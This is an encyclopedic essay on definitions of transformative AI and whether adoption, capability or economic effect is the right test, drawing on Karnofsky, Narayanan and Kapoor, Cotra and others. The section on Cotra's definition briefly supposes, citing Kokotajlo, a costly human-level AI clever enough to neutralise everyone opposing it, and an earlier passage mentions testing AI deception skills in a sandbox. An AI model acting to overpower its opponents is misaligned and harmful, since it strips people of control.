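# Broad adoption as a test of transformative AI

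## What "transformative AI" was coined to mean

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that causes a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Holden Karnofsky introduced the term in 2016 at the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaking organisation, to name the kind of AI that mattered most to its giving. Other people have since used "transformative" for much smaller changes, and they disagree about how to tell whether AI is transformative. Some count users, while others look at what the systems can do or how much the economy and society have changed.

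ChatGPT made the disagreement concrete. OpenAI released the chatbot on 30 November 2022, and it had a million users in under a week (Mollman, *ChatGPT gained 1 million users in under a week*, 2022). Willison, a software developer, quotes on his blog an account of a betting pool in which OpenAI employees guessed the first week's numbers. The highest guess was 100,000.

Soon after ChatGPT launched, a user of LessWrong, a forum with many readers who follow AI safety, asked *Is ChatGPT TAI?* (TAI is short for transformative AI). The user leaned towards yes, because people had adopted ChatGPT so quickly and Google had apparently declared a "code red" over the threat to its search business. The user also asked where the line was if the answer was no.

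Three people answered, but none of them addressed the million users or quoted a definition of transformative AI, though one had existed for six years. One wrote that ChatGPT still could not do some of the key things. Another, trevor, thought nobody could tell, since OpenAI had trained the system to seem less intelligent than it was, which a commenter disputed. Vladimir_Nesov thought its potential capabilities might be enough after some upgrades, but that it lacked the skills to work on its own, and that even with them it would not "necessarily change things quickly". The replies were therefore about what ChatGPT could do and how quickly things would change, although the asker's evidence was mainly about use.

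### Why Karnofsky wanted a new term

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, was trying to decide which causes to fund. He judged a cause partly by how many people it affects and how deeply, and his organisation practised "hits-based giving", which means backing projects that are unlikely to succeed but would have an enormous effect if they did. In US policy, it had looked at reforms worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. He thought it was fair to hold AI to a higher standard, and asked whether it could compare with the most significant developments in history. He expected that most causes could not, but thought there was a serious possibility that AI could match developments such as the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

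Existing terms did not suit this purpose because they compared machines with people. Nick Bostrom had defined superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) meant a machine that could do any intellectual task a human can, and high-level machine intelligence meant a system that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Karnofsky wanted a term that could also cover a system that read the scientific literature, proposed hypotheses and designed experiments well enough to speed up science enormously, but was useless at most jobs. He said a leap in surveillance might also count, depending on how it played out.

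He had a practical reason for defining the term this broadly. If there are many ways to build transformative AI, and most of them do not require copying everything a brain does, then it is more likely to arrive. This was one reason he estimated at least a 10% chance of it within 20 years.

### Two definitions that can come apart

Karnofsky's short definition covers AI that "precipitates a transition" as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, or larger. He admitted that this leaves a great deal to judgment, so he added a detailed definition, which AI meets if it fits at least one of these descriptions:

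- AI systems that could do everything human scientists need to do, without human help, to develop some other technology, where people eventually credit that technology as the main driver of a transition on the same scale.
- AI systems that could perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up the majority of full-time jobs worldwide, or over 50% of total world wages, or both.
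- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or another technology centred on AI that becomes advanced enough to be the main driver of such a transition.

The short definition is about effects, so no system can meet it before a transition has begun, however capable the system is. The description in terms of jobs and wages is about capability, with a condition on cost, so a system could meet it before it had any customers. The description in terms of scientists involves both capability and effects. The AI only has to be capable of doing the research unaided (Karnofsky notes that human scientists might in practice keep working beside it), but the resulting technology has to change the world, which nobody can confirm until it has.

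He says that neither definition strictly implies the other, and it is easy to construct counterexamples in both directions. Suppose a system could do most of the world's paid work at human cost, but licensing rules, distrust and long contracts kept people in their jobs for decades. It would meet the detailed definition but fail the short one until those jobs changed hands. Now suppose a system always needs a scientist to check its reasoning, but makes each scientist twenty times as productive. It could set off a new industrial revolution without ever doing research unaided or being able to take over most jobs. It could perhaps fit the detailed definition as a technology "centred on AI", but only on a loose reading.

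Karnofsky thought such gaps probably wouldn't matter much. He thought anything that met the detailed definition would "quite likely" meet the short one, and he remarks in passing that AI able to do most jobs would probably be enough for a major economic transformation. This is reasonable, but it assumes that employers would buy the system, that the law would let them, and that they would reorganize their businesses to suit it. Much of the later argument is about these assumptions.

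Karnofsky offered the detailed definition partly to help people judge whether someone had *developed* transformative AI, and he used it in his predictions where detail helped. Under its wording about jobs, his forecast for the two decades after 2016 could come true in a year when the economic figures looked ordinary. Neither definition mentions the number of users. Two of his colleagues later refined the term. Luke Muehlhauser clarified the size of the change, and Ajeya Cotra clarified what a system would have to be able to do.

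### Smaller and looser meanings

Allan Dafoe, who directed the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford, deliberately chose a lower bar. Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, reserves the phrase "revolutionary impacts" for changes on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, notes that other people apply "transformative" to the "mundane reorganization of industries", and places his own sense between the two. He thought a wider concept lets researchers join the broader conversation about AI, most of which is not about revolutions, but may distract them from the largest effects. He settled on the middle sense because large changes can start small. He points out that most people who saw the first domesticated plants or the first steam engines would not have thought them revolutionary. Penicillin took about ten years to get from Fleming's discovery to a convincing proof of concept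 and a major funder.

A year later, Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, used stronger wording again, comparing transformative AI with the industrial revolution, though only in a note at the back that describes their research centre. Their survey of 2,000 American adults instead asked about a capability, that of machines able to do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person. The median respondent gave a 54% chance that such machines would exist by 2028.

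| Source | Wording | Size of change | Must the change have happened? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, short definition | "precipitates a transition" | Agricultural or industrial revolution, or larger | Yes, or at least have begun |
| Dafoe | "could lead to radical changes in welfare, wealth, or power" | Radical, but possibly short of a revolution | No |
| Zhang and Dafoe | "long-term impacts may be as profound as the industrial revolution" | Industrial revolution | No |

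Definitions that use "could lead" or "may be" allow someone to call a system transformative before it has transformed anything, while one that uses "precipitates" does not. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022) discuss these definitions alongside one by Horowitz, which covers AI that goes beyond a narrow task but falls short of superintelligence, and which mentions no effect on the world. They found all four ambiguous, for example about what counts as "radical", and proposed three levels of transformation instead.

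Business and government writers use the word even more freely. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone cite a Deloitte report on how AI "is transforming" the financial ecosystem, a Brookings report on how it is transforming the world, and a White House statement that AI was "quickly transforming American life and American business". All three date from 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT. The claims may well have been true in their writers' sense, since a bank that automates its fraud checks has changed how it works. But as Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone say, such changes fall far short of the industrial revolution, and a reader who sees "transformative" in both kinds of document could easily take the modest claim as evidence for the much larger one.

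Ordinary people use the word "change" just as loosely. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI Hype*, a report for European policymakers that adopts Dafoe's middle sense, cites a 2024 Ipsos survey in which half the respondents said AI products had already profoundly changed their lives. Only 36% expected AI to boost the economy. These answers are compatible only if AI can profoundly change someone's life in ways that economists would barely notice.

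LawAI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review of 101 definitions of terms for advanced AI, places "transformative AI" among the terms that describe impact on society. It praises such terms for keeping attention on what happens to society and inviting comparison with earlier technologies, but warns that people may only be able to apply the label in retrospect, once the systems have had time to spread through the economy. Agreeing on how large the effects must be does not remove this problem. Regulators who wait until they can apply the label will act late. They could act earlier by judging systems on capability, but would risk preparing for a transition that does not come.

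### From capability to effect

The asker on LessWrong had offered several kinds of evidence: ChatGPT beat Google on some queries, a million people had tried it, and a large company felt threatened. These belong to different stages in how a machine changes the world.

Capability is what a system can do when someone sets it up properly, whether or not anyone uses it for that. Reach is the share of people or firms that use the system at all. Depth of use is how much of their work those users do with it, and how far they have reorganised around it. The counterfactual effect is the difference between the world with the technology and the world that would have existed without it. Economists use "diffusion" to mean the process by which a technology spreads through an economy and people fit it into their work and institutions.

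Suppose, for example, that a system, given a firm's templates and a page of instructions, can write a supply agreement that an experienced lawyer would approve with few changes. The system has this capability even if it has no reach. The firm's clients may forbid uploading their documents, its insurer may not cover mistakes in machine drafts, or the partners may not have heard of the system.

Adoption can spread quickly once those obstacles go and still have little effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of lawyers use the system, but each for only 5% of their drafting, mostly to reword an awkward clause. That is 4% of all drafting. If the system saves 30% of the time on that work, total drafting time falls by 1.2%, and if drafting fills a fifth of a lawyer's week, the profession saves about a quarter of one per cent of its hours. If the same 80% used it for 90% of their drafting,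 the saving would be more than 4% of all hours, eighteen times as much. Any count of users, such as a survey asking only whether lawyers use AI, would give the same figure in both cases.

Deep use does not guarantee a large effect either. A firm might produce every first draft with AI, move its junior lawyers to reviewing, and charge by the contract instead of by the hour. But if its old document software already filled in the templates almost as fast, the firm has gained little. The deal may still wait three weeks for the other side to negotiate. Or both sides may spend the hours they save writing and reading longer contracts. To find the counterfactual effect, one has to ask what would be different without the system, such as whether contracts would cost more or whether small businesses would go without them.

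A technology can be transformative without wide adoption, which matters for anyone who wants to use adoption as a test. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone give the example of nuclear weapons, which transformed warfare and international relations. Few economists would class them as a general-purpose technology, meaning one that keeps improving, comes into use in most sectors and prompts further inventions, as electricity did. Mass surveillance with AI could also be transformative with only a handful of users. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone argue that a government with enough money can already carry it out, and that whether it permanently weakens dissent depends more on politics than on technology.

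People usually look for economic effects in two statistics, gross domestic product (GDP) and total factor productivity. GDP is the market value of everything a country produces in a year, and world GDP is the same total for all countries, adjusted for inflation. Total factor productivity is the part of output growth that additional labour and capital do not explain. If output grows by 3% and extra workers and machines account for 2 points, total factor productivity accounts for the remaining 1. A law firm that produced 10% more contracts with the same staff hours and equipment would add to total factor productivity, if statisticians had a good way of counting contracts.

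## The view that use is what counts

People who judge a technology by its use disagree about which kind of use matters. Some look at reach, and think a technology has already altered the world once it is in use across most of life. Others look at depth, and expect little to change until people have reorganised their work around the technology. ChatGPT's first million users would impress people who look at reach, but those who look at depth would want to know what those users were still doing with it a year later.

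### Use across most of life

The case for reach rests on general-purpose technologies such as electricity. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg asked in the title of a 1995 paper whether these technologies are "engines of growth". Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone adopt Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar's definition, in which a general-purpose technology starts with a lot of room for improvement. Eventually it is widely used, has many different uses and has many spillover effects, which are effects on people and industries beyond those that make and buy it.

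Wide use is only one of these four criteria, and it is not the same as having many uses. Most people own something with a zip, but zips only close things, whereas electricity lights rooms, drives motors and carries telephone calls. The word "eventually" also matters because, as Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone note, such technologies often raise productivity only after engineers have made some of the possible improvements and others have invented things to go with them. A technology can therefore be well on its way to meeting all four criteria while its economic effect is still small.

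Reach might still be a good sign of a large effect, because people come to depend on what they use everywhere. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone point out that trying to do without electricity now would very likely kill a catastrophic number of people, since healthcare and international trade rely on it. Technologies don't usually become such a large part of people's lives without doing a lot for them. This is the most plausible argument for judging a technology by its reach, though a survey that counts users does not measure how much they depend on the technology.

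### Three levels of transformation

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use this history to define transformation. They think every transformation involves practically irreversible change. Following Aviel Verbruggen, they call a change irreversible if it lasts a long time, is impossible or extremely costly to undo, and creates, destroys or damages something that has no functional equivalent. They add "practically" because nobody can be sure that a change is irreversible in theory. A change qualifies if no motivated group could reverse it. They then ask how broad the change is (how many parts of life it affects) and how extreme it is (how large it is for its period).

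These dimensions give them three levels:

- *Narrowly transformative AI* could bring practically irreversible change to one domain, such as warfare or education. Their historical comparison is the effect of nuclear weapons on warfare.
- *Transformative AI* could bring practically irreversible change to most important aspects of life and society, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did.
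- *Radically transformative AI* could do the same, and could also radically change the measures of human progress and well-being, or reverse trends that people had thought practically irreversible. The comparison here is with the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

Only the radical level is transformative AI in Karnofsky's sense. The middle level is also called transformative AI, but it involves a smaller change. One key indicator of the middle level is a pervasive rise in economic productivity, or "productivity bonus".

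Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone define each level by what AI *could* do, because nobody can be certain in advance how much a type of AI will change society. Under their definition, as under Dafoe's, a system could qualify before anyone had used it.

Writing before ChatGPT, they thought that wider use of the AI of that time could plausibly transform a single domain without further technical advances. For example, drone swarms might change war irreversibly. They left it to future research whether wide adoption of that AI would also reach the middle level. They say one might argue that it would if ubiquitous machine learning led to practically irreversible change in most important aspects of life. But this condition is about what changes, so knowing how many people use AI is not enough to tell whether AI has met it.

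Counting the users of any single product also has a problem. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone find no clear evidence that one technology has ever caused change on the scale of the industrial revolution by itself. Clusters of technologies seem to have done so together, perhaps in combination with other social factors. AI may be such a cluster, since it includes language processing, computer vision and robotic learning. If so, ChatGPT's popularity would show the adoption of only one part of AI.

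### Impact comes with diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known argument from depth in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean minor. They think AI will affect society through the same slow process as earlier general-purpose technologies.

That process runs from invention through innovation to diffusion. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine learning conference in Seoul, explained it with electricity. Invention meant discovering the principles of electromagnetism. Innovation meant building appliances, since nobody uses electricity directly, and diffusion was the gradual process by which people took the appliances up. For AI, he and Kapoor divide the process into four stages. In slides for a talk at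 the World Bank, Narayanan gave each stage an example from software and a way of measuring it:

| Stage | Example from software | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Methods and capabilities | Large language models | Benchmarks |
| Products and applications | A code editor with AI built in | Uplift studies, which test how much a product helps people |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys |
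| Adaptation | Software made to suit each person or team | Economic indicators |

Most figures on AI adoption come from surveys, so they measure early adoption. The large effects come from adaptation, when organisations, laws and habits change to suit the technology. Narayanan says that adaptation takes decades and that in July 2026 it had "not really started yet", even among software engineers, who took up AI early. He speculates that if AI could write enormous programs without bugs or security holes, firms might make their own software instead of buying it.

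Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AGI is not a milestone*, explain why they expect AI's effects to come only with diffusion. Someone has to turn a model into a product that does a particular job. Firms then have to train their staff and change how they work, and countries need laws and norms that allow those changes. Most of these obstacles lie outside the AI system, so a more capable model does not remove them. Narayanan's keynote gives the example of new medical treatments, which often need clinical trials that involve thousands of people and take 10 to 15 years. Even if a computer proposed better drugs, they would still need those trials.

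Many people can use a technology while using it for very little of their work. In his World Bank slides, Narayanan cited a figure of 40% of American adults using generative AI, along with an estimate that they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. He put the resulting gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. These ranges are consistent if AI saves a quarter of the time in the hours when people use it, a calculation that doesn't depend on the 40% figure.

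Narayanan and Kapoor say that people who call AI adoption unprecedentedly fast confuse diffusion with deployment. A company can deploy a new capability to hundreds of millions of people almost instantly, but those people may not use it. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) reports that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, less than 1% of users used them on any given day. A majority of doctors told the American Medical Association that they used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023.

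They are especially critical of a popular chart that shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in about two months, far sooner than Facebook or Netflix. Social networks grow slowly at first because they are not much use until other people join, and Netflix required a subscription. Two months is also too short for people to have changed how they work. The same objection applies to the LessWrong user's point about a million users in a week.

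These examples are good evidence that wide reach can make use look deeper than it is, but weaker evidence that depth must grow slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that the use of thinking models rose dramatically once OpenAI released GPT-5, which switched between models automatically. Part of the obstacle was apparently that users had to choose a model themselves. OpenAI removed that obstacle by changing its product, but a hospital's liability rules would take much longer to change.

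### Why AGI would not be a milestone

If AI's effects depend on diffusion, it matters less when a particular system is built. Narayanan and Kapoor make this point by comparing AGI with the atomic bomb. The bomb was a sensible goal for the Manhattan Project because an explosion is impossible to miss and the weapon changed the world almost at once. They expect AGI to have neither property. They predict that researchers will disagree about whether a system qualifies, and that a company's announcement that it has built AGI will give businesses and governments no reason to act differently.

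Narayanan and Kapoor trace the trouble to how people define AGI. People care about AGI because of the effects they expect it to have, but they want to define it by properties of the system, which are only loosely connected to those effects. They think OpenAI's 2018 definition, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", describes the world rather than the system. Whether an AI can outperform a medical researcher, for example, depends partly on whether society lets AI systems run large experiments on people. They add that nobody can reproduce the complexity of real work in a laboratory well enough to find out what a system could do in most jobs. In their view, people will learn that only by using AI widely, so they can meaningfully call a system AGI only in retrospect.

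On this view, wide use not only produces the effects but is also the only conclusive test of capability, at least for capabilities as broad as "most economically valuable work". That seems too strong as a general rule, since an employer can learn a lot about a system from a trial in one department. It also fits poorly with Narayanan and Kapoor's plan, described in their guide, to turn their project for testing AI agents into an early warning system that identifies when agents cross capability thresholds for "transformative real-world impacts". They regard such thresholds as necessary for those impacts but not always sufficient. If so, a threshold in a particular field could matter a great deal to the people who work in it, even if no single threshold matters to the whole economy.

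### Software engineering and recursive self-improvement

Software engineering is a useful test for the argument from depth, because coding agents are very capable and few regulations hold them back. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) claim in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* that there is now enough evidence to reject the idea that mass layoffs follow once AI passes a certain level of capability. They describe knowledge work as a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich". Engineers decide what to build, write and debug the code, and then test, release and maintain a product for which they are accountable. AI mainly speeds up the writing and debugging.

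In his keynote, Narayanan estimated that this middle part is perhaps a third of the work. If AI eliminated it and the rest stayed the same, each engineer could do one and a half times as much work. He thinks the deciding and delivering are growing, which would make the gain smaller. He also says that in every case of AI layoffs the two of them examined, the company was under financial pressure and found it convenient to blame AI.

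The calculation depends on AI not also taking over deciding and delivering. Narayanan and Kapoor say that more capable AI will not, by capability alone, overcome those layers' resistance to automation. The absence of layoffs so far is some evidence for this, but it does not rule out a later change, particularly if the delay comes from things that AI may learn to do.

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives soon, was surprised that Narayanan and Kapoor had said so little about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. In their guide, they replied that such improvement would not lead to superintelligence, because a better technical design cannot overcome obstacles outside the system. They declined to answer him point by point because they thought he had mostly talked past them.

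Narayanan returned to recursive self-improvement in July 2026 and said he took seriously the companies pursuing it. He noted that the term could mean anything from automated tuning to replacing the creativity of the world's entire AI research community. He expected AI to be better at improving things that are easy to check, such as its own speed, than at becoming more creative. He called the normal technology framework correct "unless and until" a discontinuity such as self-improvement makes the future unlike the past.

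### The QWERTY keyboard

The QWERTY layout is a test of whether wide use is enough for a transformation. It dates from an 1878 typewriter patent, and most people who type on a Latin-alphabet keyboard still use it. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone give it as an example of lock-in, which happens when so many people use something that changing course becomes extremely difficult. They note that it is commonly thought not to be the best arrangement of keys. Despite its enormous reach and the difficulty of reversing it, the layout has had a small counterfactual effect, because if another layout had become standard in the nineteenth century, people would have typed the same letters and novels, perhaps a little faster.

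QWERTY is also a problem for depth of use as a measure. A typist who uses QWERTY uses it for all of her typing, and her training and muscle memory are built around it. The argument from dependence looks weaker too. If the layout disappeared tomorrow, millions of people would lose weeks to retraining, which shows how much they rely on it now, but not that the world would have been worse if they had learned another layout from the start.

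The best reply is that QWERTY is the wrong sort of thing to test. People adopted typewriters and computers, and the layout came with them. It has one use and few spillovers, so it fails the criteria of Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar however many people use it. This is a good reply, but it relies on the variety of uses and the further inventions they lead to, rather than on the number of users.

The internet is a harder case because it does meet those criteria. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone list it among the general-purpose technologies. In his World Bank slides, Narayanan observed that it now mediates most knowledge work, which would have sounded crazy in its early days. He added that it has destroyed some professions but has had only small effects on productivity. The internet has arguably transformed daily life anyway, so wide and varied use may be enough for a transformation in a looser sense,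 but it is not enough for one in Karnofsky's sense. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone judge that even electricity and the internal combustion engine did not by themselves change civilisation as fundamentally as the agricultural revolution did.

### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons transformed war even though only a few states have them, so a technology can transform an important domain without being widely used. Someone who defends wide use as the test might answer that the weapons reach everyone, because everyone lives under the threat of nuclear war. But this means counting the people whom the weapons affect, and a survey of users would miss nearly all of them.

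Restricting the claim to economic change is more promising. A technology that improves one small sector cannot raise GDP by much unless its benefits spread. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be uneven and the weakest sector to hold back long-term growth. So something has to spread widely for the economy to change as much as it did in the industrial revolution.

The technology that is widely adopted need not be AI. Suppose that a dozen laboratories used AI to invent a very cheap source of energy, which the rest of the world then adopted. AI would have only a few thousand users, but it could still set off the transition, much as in Karnofsky's description of AI that does the work of scientists. The new energy source would face the usual obstacles to diffusion, as Narayanan and Kapoor could point out, so the transition might take decades. But a survey of AI use would still miss its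 cause.

Harm requires even less adoption. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) replies to the journalist Derek Thompson, who discussed whether AI is normal in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). By Kapoor and Narayanan's account, Thompson agreed with them that AI would affect jobs slowly, but thought its cyber and biological risks set it apart from earlier technologies. They replied that their argument about misuse had never depended on slow diffusion, since an attacker can cause harm without waiting for an organisation to adopt AI. That argument depends on whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society prepares. They still prefer investment in society's defences to emergency restrictions on AI companies, but they accept that a few people could do serious damage with AI while most firms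 were still learning to use it.

A narrow use can also have broad effects. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone class surveillance and autonomous weapons as narrowly transformative, but admit that one might expect much wider consequences if these technologies led to a durable authoritarian state or an unprecedented war between great powers. Requiring wide use is therefore reasonable if the transformation consists of people and firms working differently, but not if it comes through power or violence.

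### What would count against "normal technology"?

Narayanan calls AI both normal and transformative on the scale of the industrial revolution, which makes it hard to see what would count as abnormal. An interviewer for Persuasion raised this objection, saying that something on the scale of electricity still felt "pretty abnormal" even if it took decades. Narayanan answered that everyone should take AI seriously, and that he disagreed with the many claims that the transformation would happen over a year or two. A reader of the original essay, commenting in German, asked what evidence would refute the thesis if slow and fast diffusion, and small and large harms, can all count as normal.

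Narayanan and Kapoor answer objections of this kind in a guide they published in September 2025. They say that their thesis is about causes, and that a long chain of steps connects a new capability to its effects on society, with many points where people can intervene. In their view, anyone who accepts this accepts the thesis, whatever effects they expect AI to have. They concede that many readers will find it "almost tautological", and they call it a "very weak claim". They think it is worth making because people who expect superintelligence soon have a different picture of how AI will affect the world.

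This deals with only part of the objection. Few people would deny that AI has to be in use somewhere before it has effects. The prediction that adaptation takes decades is a separate and much riskier claim, and it is the one that matters for deciding whether AI has transformed the economy yet. If firms in many sectors reorganised around AI within three years and output rose sharply, AI's capabilities would still have had their effects through use, but Narayanan and Kapoor would have been badly wrong about how long that takes.

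When asked what the world will look like in 2027, Narayanan and Kapoor answer that it will be pretty much like 2025. They acknowledge in a footnote to the guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. They also say that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's view of the thesis, since they expect slow effects even if capabilities advance rapidly. Evidence against it therefore has to come from how fast firms reorganise and what happens to the economy when they do.

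## The view that what a system can do is what counts

How fast firms reorganise depends on much besides AI. Suppose two countries have access to the same model, but only one lets it prescribe medicines. Doctors there might use it every day, and a survey would find a large difference between the countries even though the model is the same. People who judge AI by its capability think that adoption figures mostly measure laws, habits, prices and politics, and that learning about AI requires testing the systems themselves.

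They also have a practical reason, which is that someone who has to write a law or retrain a workforce needs some sign of AI's effects before they arrive. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) present a test that OpenAI built from professional work, and they call adoption rates and GDP growth "lagging indicators". Because diffusion is slow, they prefer to measure what models can do before most people use them. Narayanan and Kapoor instead take slow diffusion as a reason to care less about capability.

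An early sign matters most if some effects are irreversible. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, the AI forecaster Kokotajlo focuses on the point of no return, when people have lost most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. He thinks it could easily come before world GDP growth speeds up. To accelerate the whole economy, AI has to be cheaper than the workers it replaces, and firms have to test new products and build factories. A single system that advises a political faction could be worth running even at a million dollars a day. Kokotajlo argues that different capabilities would cause the two events, with different delays, so there is little reason to expect them together, though he doesn't claim that the point of no return must come first.

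### Potential, not deployment

In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Dafoe, compared nine definitions of AGI (2023). They proposed six principles for a good definition, one of which was "Focus on Potential, not Deployment". Under this principle, a system that demonstrably can do the required tasks well enough would count as AGI even if nobody had released it. A definition based on labour replacement would therefore avoid requiring deployment by measuring how much labour AI could replace rather than how much it has replaced.

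Their main reason is that deployment brings in legal and social obstacles unrelated to the technology. It also raises ethical and safety concerns, because some of the skills that testers may want to measure, such as deception or advanced biochemistry, are dangerous. Testers can measure these skills in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the outside world, unless the definition requires real use. In that case, somebody would have to release a dangerous system to find out whether it qualified.

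Morris and colleagues apply the principle to OpenAI's definition of AGI, which is based on "most economically valuable work". They like its focus on performance but object that a system has to be in use before it can produce any economic value, so they would reword the definition to remove the need to wait. Narayanan and Kapoor criticise the definition on similar grounds but conclude instead that people have to wait for wide use.

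The levels combine performance with generality. A "Competent" AGI does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the median adult who has the relevant skill, an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, and an "Exceptional" one the 99th. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues put ChatGPT and its rivals at the "Emerging" level, roughly that of an unskilled person, although the models already wrote short essays competently. They predicted that Competent AGI "may precipitate rapid societal change once achieved", but their definition does not require such change.

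A system's potential is harder to separate from its use than the principle suggests. Morris and colleagues rate DALL-E 2, an image generator, as Expert because it drew better than most people can. They say it might only have been Competent in practice, because most users found it too hard to write prompts that produced its best results. They also want tests to approximate performance in real use rather than under ideal conditions. A rating under their principle can therefore ignore law and politics, but it still has to account for how well people can use the system.

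They proposed no test of their own and left open which tasks should count and what share of them a system must pass. They thought testers would have to keep adding new tasks because nobody can list everything a general intelligence could do. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a follow-up from Google, says the field still lacks empirical grounding. It starts by listing the aspects of human cognition that an AGI should match.

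### Cotra's tenfold test

Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky's colleague, defines transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if it were "used everywhere that it would be economically profitable to use it". A system can therefore meet her definition before it has had that effect. Kokotajlo quotes the definition and calls it apparently standard.

Let *g* be the world's growth rate without the software, and *G* the rate if everyone used the software wherever it paid to do so. The software is transformative if *G* is at least 10*g*. If *g* is 3% a year, *G* must be at least 30%, which would cut the time the world economy takes to double from about 23 years to less than three.

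The measured growth rate does not appear in this inequality because Cotra assumes adoption instead of observing it. Her definition is worded in terms of growth, which is an effect, but it describes a capability. A car with a top speed of 200 kilometres an hour still has that top speed in a country where the limit is 100. Similarly, software could meet Cotra's definition in a year when the world economy grew by only 3% because hardly any firms had bought it yet.

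Cotra's assumption rules out ignorance and habit as obstacles, because a firm that has never heard of a profitable system counts as if it were using it. But her test still depends on price. Kokotajlo imagines a human-level AGI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. Few employers could use it at a profit, so it would probably fail the test, even though in his story it is clever enough to neutralise everyone who opposes it. That would be a serious gap for people who want to use the definition as a warning of danger.

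Laws complicate the adoption test. If a hospital has to pay a large fine for using an AI doctor, using one is not profitable, and a government could make the same software count as less transformative by raising the fine. Anyone who leaves such laws out of the test has to imagine how an economy without them would work.

The definition also does not specify how quickly everyone adopts the software. Suppose a system would double world output and then add nothing more. If the doubling took ten years, it would raise growth from 3% to about 10% a year, far below the threshold. If it took three years, growth would be about 30%. The same system could therefore pass or fail depending on the speed of a hypothetical adoption. A system that kept speeding up invention would be a clearer case, since the faster growth could continue.

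It is also hard to check whether software meets the definition. If AI pushed growth to 30% before everyone was using it, that would be convincing evidence, but it would come too late to help anyone prepare. Slow growth could not refute the claim that the software qualifies, because defenders could always answer that adoption was incomplete. A trial in one firm would not settle the question either, because a single law firm that doubles its output can sell the extra contracts at today's prices, but if every law firm doubled its output, the price of contracts would fall.

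The remaining option is to estimate the effect by testing which work the software does and at what cost, then putting the results into a model of the economy. The estimate will depend heavily on the model, but researchers can run the tests before the software is adopted.

### Saturated benchmarks and claims of AGI

AI has made very fast progress on some of the hardest tests. FrontierMath Tier 4, the top tier of a benchmark run by the research organisation Epoch AI, consists of research-level mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that the best system solved about 5% of the original 50 problems when the tier launched in July 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set. It then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared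 the tier saturated, meaning that scores on it no longer distinguished the best systems.

*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes an Epoch AI update that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and left 43 problems in the top tier. But these corrections can't explain the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a perfect mathematician would have scored 58%, and the best AI scored about 5%.

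ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, measures how well a system copes with something unfamiliar. The system enters a small game-like environment without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of the environments, but the best AI score when the benchmark was released in March 2026 was about 0.5%. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, reports that six months later Astra's score depended on the harness, the software around a model that shows it the environment, manages its memory and passes on its moves. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% on one that used memory features designed by OpenAI. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, claims, based on the higher score, that Astra saturates the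 benchmark.

The 62.7% score is the one to use when comparing Astra with a rival. But capability assumes a proper setup, so 99.9% is arguably the right figure, provided that the setup contains no hints about the games and is also available to customers. A 37-point gap on the same day makes it hard to treat "what the system can do" as a single quantity.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to Zeeb's *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks Explained* (2026). The ARC Prize Foundation said in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that it was not claiming Astra is AGI.

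People had made such claims before. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the best language models were already AGI because they could discuss so many topics and perform so many tasks. Morris and colleagues replied that a model also has to perform those tasks reliably. In 2025 the economist Tyler Cowen thought that o3, an OpenAI model that could search the web and use tools as it reasoned, was AGI.

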